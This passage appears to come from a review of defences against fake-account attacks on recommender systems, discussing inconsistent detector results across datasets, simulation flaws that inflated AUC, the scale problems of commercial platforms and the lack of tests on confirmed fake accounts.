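Neither catalogue size nor the number of ratings per user explains the pattern. Changing the recommender altered the order again. In tests with copied accounts, detection worked better with factors from ordinary matrix factorisation than with LightGCN's on MovieLens, but worse on CiaoDVD. Operators therefore can't predict from published results how well a detector will work on their own data.

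Simulated attacks can also contain flaws that make detection look easier than it is. In one of Swarup and colleagues' tests, a detector based on the order of each user's purchases had an AUC above 0.999 against copied accounts. The AUC was this high because the simulation always put the target items last and spaced the purchases at regular intervals. After they corrected this, the AUC fell to 0.90. Few studies look for such flaws, so other near-perfect detection rates may have similar causes.

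Commercial services have advantages that none of these data sets reproduce. Mao and colleagues list the cost of creating accounts, checks on the timing of activity, and systems that detect bots and networks of fraudsters. They say their benchmark results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms. On a platform with a million users, a 1 per cent attack would need 10,000 fake accounts, which would be hard to open unnoticed, while a 0.05 per cent attack would need 500. But a detector that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of genuine users would flag 10,000 people there.

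The best evidence would come from a real campaign in which the operator knew which accounts were fake. None of these comparisons uses such data, and no published study appears to have tested filtering, damping and voting side by side on such accounts. The suspicious accounts that STOP found in commercial data don't qualify, because nobody confirmed who owned them. A service that has caught fake accounts could run this test by restoring their ratings to an old copy of its data and measuring how far each defence reduces the target's appearances, though the results would cover only the attackers the service had caught.
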